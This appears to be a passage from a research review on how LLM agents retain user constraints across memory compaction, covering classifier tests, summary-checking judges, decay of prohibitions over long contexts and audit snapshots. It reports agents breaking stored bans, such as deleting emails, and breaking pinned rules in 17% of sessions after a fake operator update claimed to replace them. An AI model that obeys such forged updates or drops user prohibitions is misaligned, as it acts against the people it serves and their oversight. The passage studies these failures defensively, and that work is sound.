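Keeping the rules also leaves less space for other content. When TypeCompact halved the text, it kept all the constraints it had labelled but only about half of the beliefs and preferences. Cutting off the second half of the text instead kept 75% of the beliefs and 63% of the preferences.

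#### Rules phrased as facts

"The patient is allergic to penicillin" contains no "never" or "must", but a medical assistant has to treat it as a ban. Zerhoudi and colleagues tested how often classifiers recognise such sentences by writing 50 safety rules in four grammatical forms. Commands, conditions and passive sentences gave the model-based grammatical classifiers no trouble at all. Statements of fact did:

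| Classifier | Facts recognised as constraints |
|---|---|
| Keyword patterns | 0% |
| Keyword patterns backed up by two models | 52% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, choosing the type of item | 62% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, judging whether an action could become unsafe without the item | 90% |

The last method, SafetyMargin, does better because it depends on what would happen without the sentence, not on the sentence's grammar. It was 4 to 10 points worse on the other three forms, which seems an acceptable tradeoff. About half of 564 safety sentences from US drug labels were statements of fact.

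People leave rules unstated when they write to an email agent, though they don't write in the style of a drug label. For example, "Sarah's husband doesn't know about the party" implies that the agent shouldn't mention the party to him. Wang and colleagues' extractor could easily miss this rule because its prompt excludes background facts unless they imply a constraint on behaviour.

It is less clear whether sorting the memory improves an agent's decisions. In 200 medical scenarios, agents chose the right action 97% of the time with TypeCompact and 92.5% of the time with summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6. But simple truncation scored 98%, so this test gives little reason to prefer the more complicated method.

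### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of check, which needs no list of constraints. It addresses a problem with how compaction normally works. The agent stops during compaction and then continues from the summary, so its later steps depend on the summary and can't expose a bad one.

The system lets the agent keep working from the full history while the summariser writes. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken about two more steps in web research, or about four in coding. A judge model then uses those steps to score the summary out of ten, checking whether it supports the same plan and contains the facts and constraints that the agent relied on. Summaries that score below seven go back for repair.

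In one example, the task was to remove calls to a function from one file but keep them in another. A summary changed this to removing the function everywhere. An agent with the full history would have left the second file alone and started testing, so its next steps would have contradicted the summary.

With two fairly small models, the system raised the task completion rate by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction. The judge rejected 1.0% to 8.5% of summaries. In a control test on coding tasks, working in parallel without the judge hardly helped, so the improvement seems to come from the judge's check. The agents also finished 11% to 40% sooner.

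For constraints, however, this is like a corrector who reads only the next page. In coding, 88% of the errors that affected the agent did so within three steps, but a ban on touching the production database may not matter for hours. Obeying a prohibition is also hard to detect in an agent's actions, since it means not doing something. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how many constraints survived. A judge that compared each summary with a stored list of constraints would cover those the agent doesn't need yet.

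### Rules that are out of date or ignored

A stored rule can remain after the user no longer wants it. Wang and colleagues define a constraint as lasting until the user changes or withdraws it, or until its scope ends, but they describe no step for removing constraints from their list. Suppose a user writes "delete nothing until I confirm" and later "fine, go ahead with the newsletters". The second message concerns a single task, so the extractor should skip it. After the next compaction, the agent would still have the ban but might have lost the permission, in which case it would ask again. If the user had written "from now on you needn't ask", the list would probably contain both rules, and only their order would show which one applies.

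Unlike the Torah that the Masoretes copied, a user's instructions can change, so a list of constraints should record the date and source of each entry and mark old rules as replaced. Only the user's own words should be able to lift a restriction, because a summary can easily misreport an agent's suggestion as the user's decision.

A rule can also stay unchanged in the agent's memory and still lose its effect. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested this without compaction. Models worked on a debugging task and, in the second turn, read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Some turns later, the user asked for a long report on the incident, and a program checked the report against each rule.

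Gamage's headline result is that compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while compliance with requirements held. The two percentages come from one prohibition, on bullet points, in one model, Mistral Large 3. This is how often that model followed six of the eight rules, in percent of 30 sessions at each length:

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
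| Include the incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Never use the word "however" | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Never write in the first person | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Never use headers | 100 | 93 | 87 |
| Never use code blocks | 100 | 77 | 53 |
| Never use bullet points | 73 | 33 | 20 |

Most of the prohibitions held up much better than the one on bullet points, and another model, Gemma 4 31B, hardly broke any rule at any length. A third, Qwen 3.5, often broke a requirement to end each reply with a set phrase. So it's too simple to conclude that prohibitions fade and requirements last.

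Judging by the table, the task seems to matter too. Bullet points and code blocks are a natural fit for a long technical report, whereas a writer can easily do without "however". Gamage acknowledges that the model's earlier replies may also have an effect, since each incident number reminds it to include the next one and each bullet point could encourage another. An agent clearing out an inbox under a ban on deleting faces the harder kind of case, because the whole task pushes it towards the forbidden action.

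Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions at least every ten turns for Mistral Large 3 and every seven for Qwen 3.5. Gamage states in the abstract that this restores compliance, but reports no experiment on it. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence. Their model nearly always complied when the constraint came right after the summary, though a reminder didn't prevent every deletion in their inbox experiment. With pinning, agents broke no rules in Chen's main test, perhaps partly because the final requests plainly conflicted with the rule. When agents received a fake operator update that supposedly replaced the pinned rules, they broke those rules in 17% of sessions.

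It's safer to enforce a constraint outside the model when a program can check it. An email program could refuse every delete command until the user presses a button, whatever the agent remembers. A program could also enforce a spending limit, but not "don't write anything that might upset the client".

### Where a family tree still helps

Sometimes there is no original to store, because the user deleted the conversation or the software saved only the summaries. In other cases, no single message states the constraint. If a user rejects three drafts in a row for sounding too formal, the rejections only imply the rule, and the first summary to state it is the closest thing to an original. An extractor that looks for instructions one message at a time would probably miss the rule. Comparing several summaries of the conversation may be the best way to recover it, provided that each was written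 directly from the conversation and not from another summary.

Suppose an agent merges notes from two helpers, and one note bans deleting client emails while the other makes an exception for spam. The stored instruction shows that the first user never allowed the exception, but not whether a summariser invented it or a second user granted it to the other helper. To find out, an investigator has to trace the exception back to the memory where it first appeared, using the log or, if the log is incomplete, errors that the memories share. The resulting family tree also shows every other memory that may have inherited the exception.

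An audit after an incident needs the intermediate snapshots as well as the original. Comparing the original with only the last snapshot can show that a constraint changed, but not which compaction changed it or whether that happened before the harmful action. With every snapshot saved, an auditor can usually find the step in a few checks. The snapshots take little space. Even 28 summaries of about 630 tokens each, the average for one of the summarisers in ConPACT, total under 18,000 tokens, less than a fifth of a single full history.
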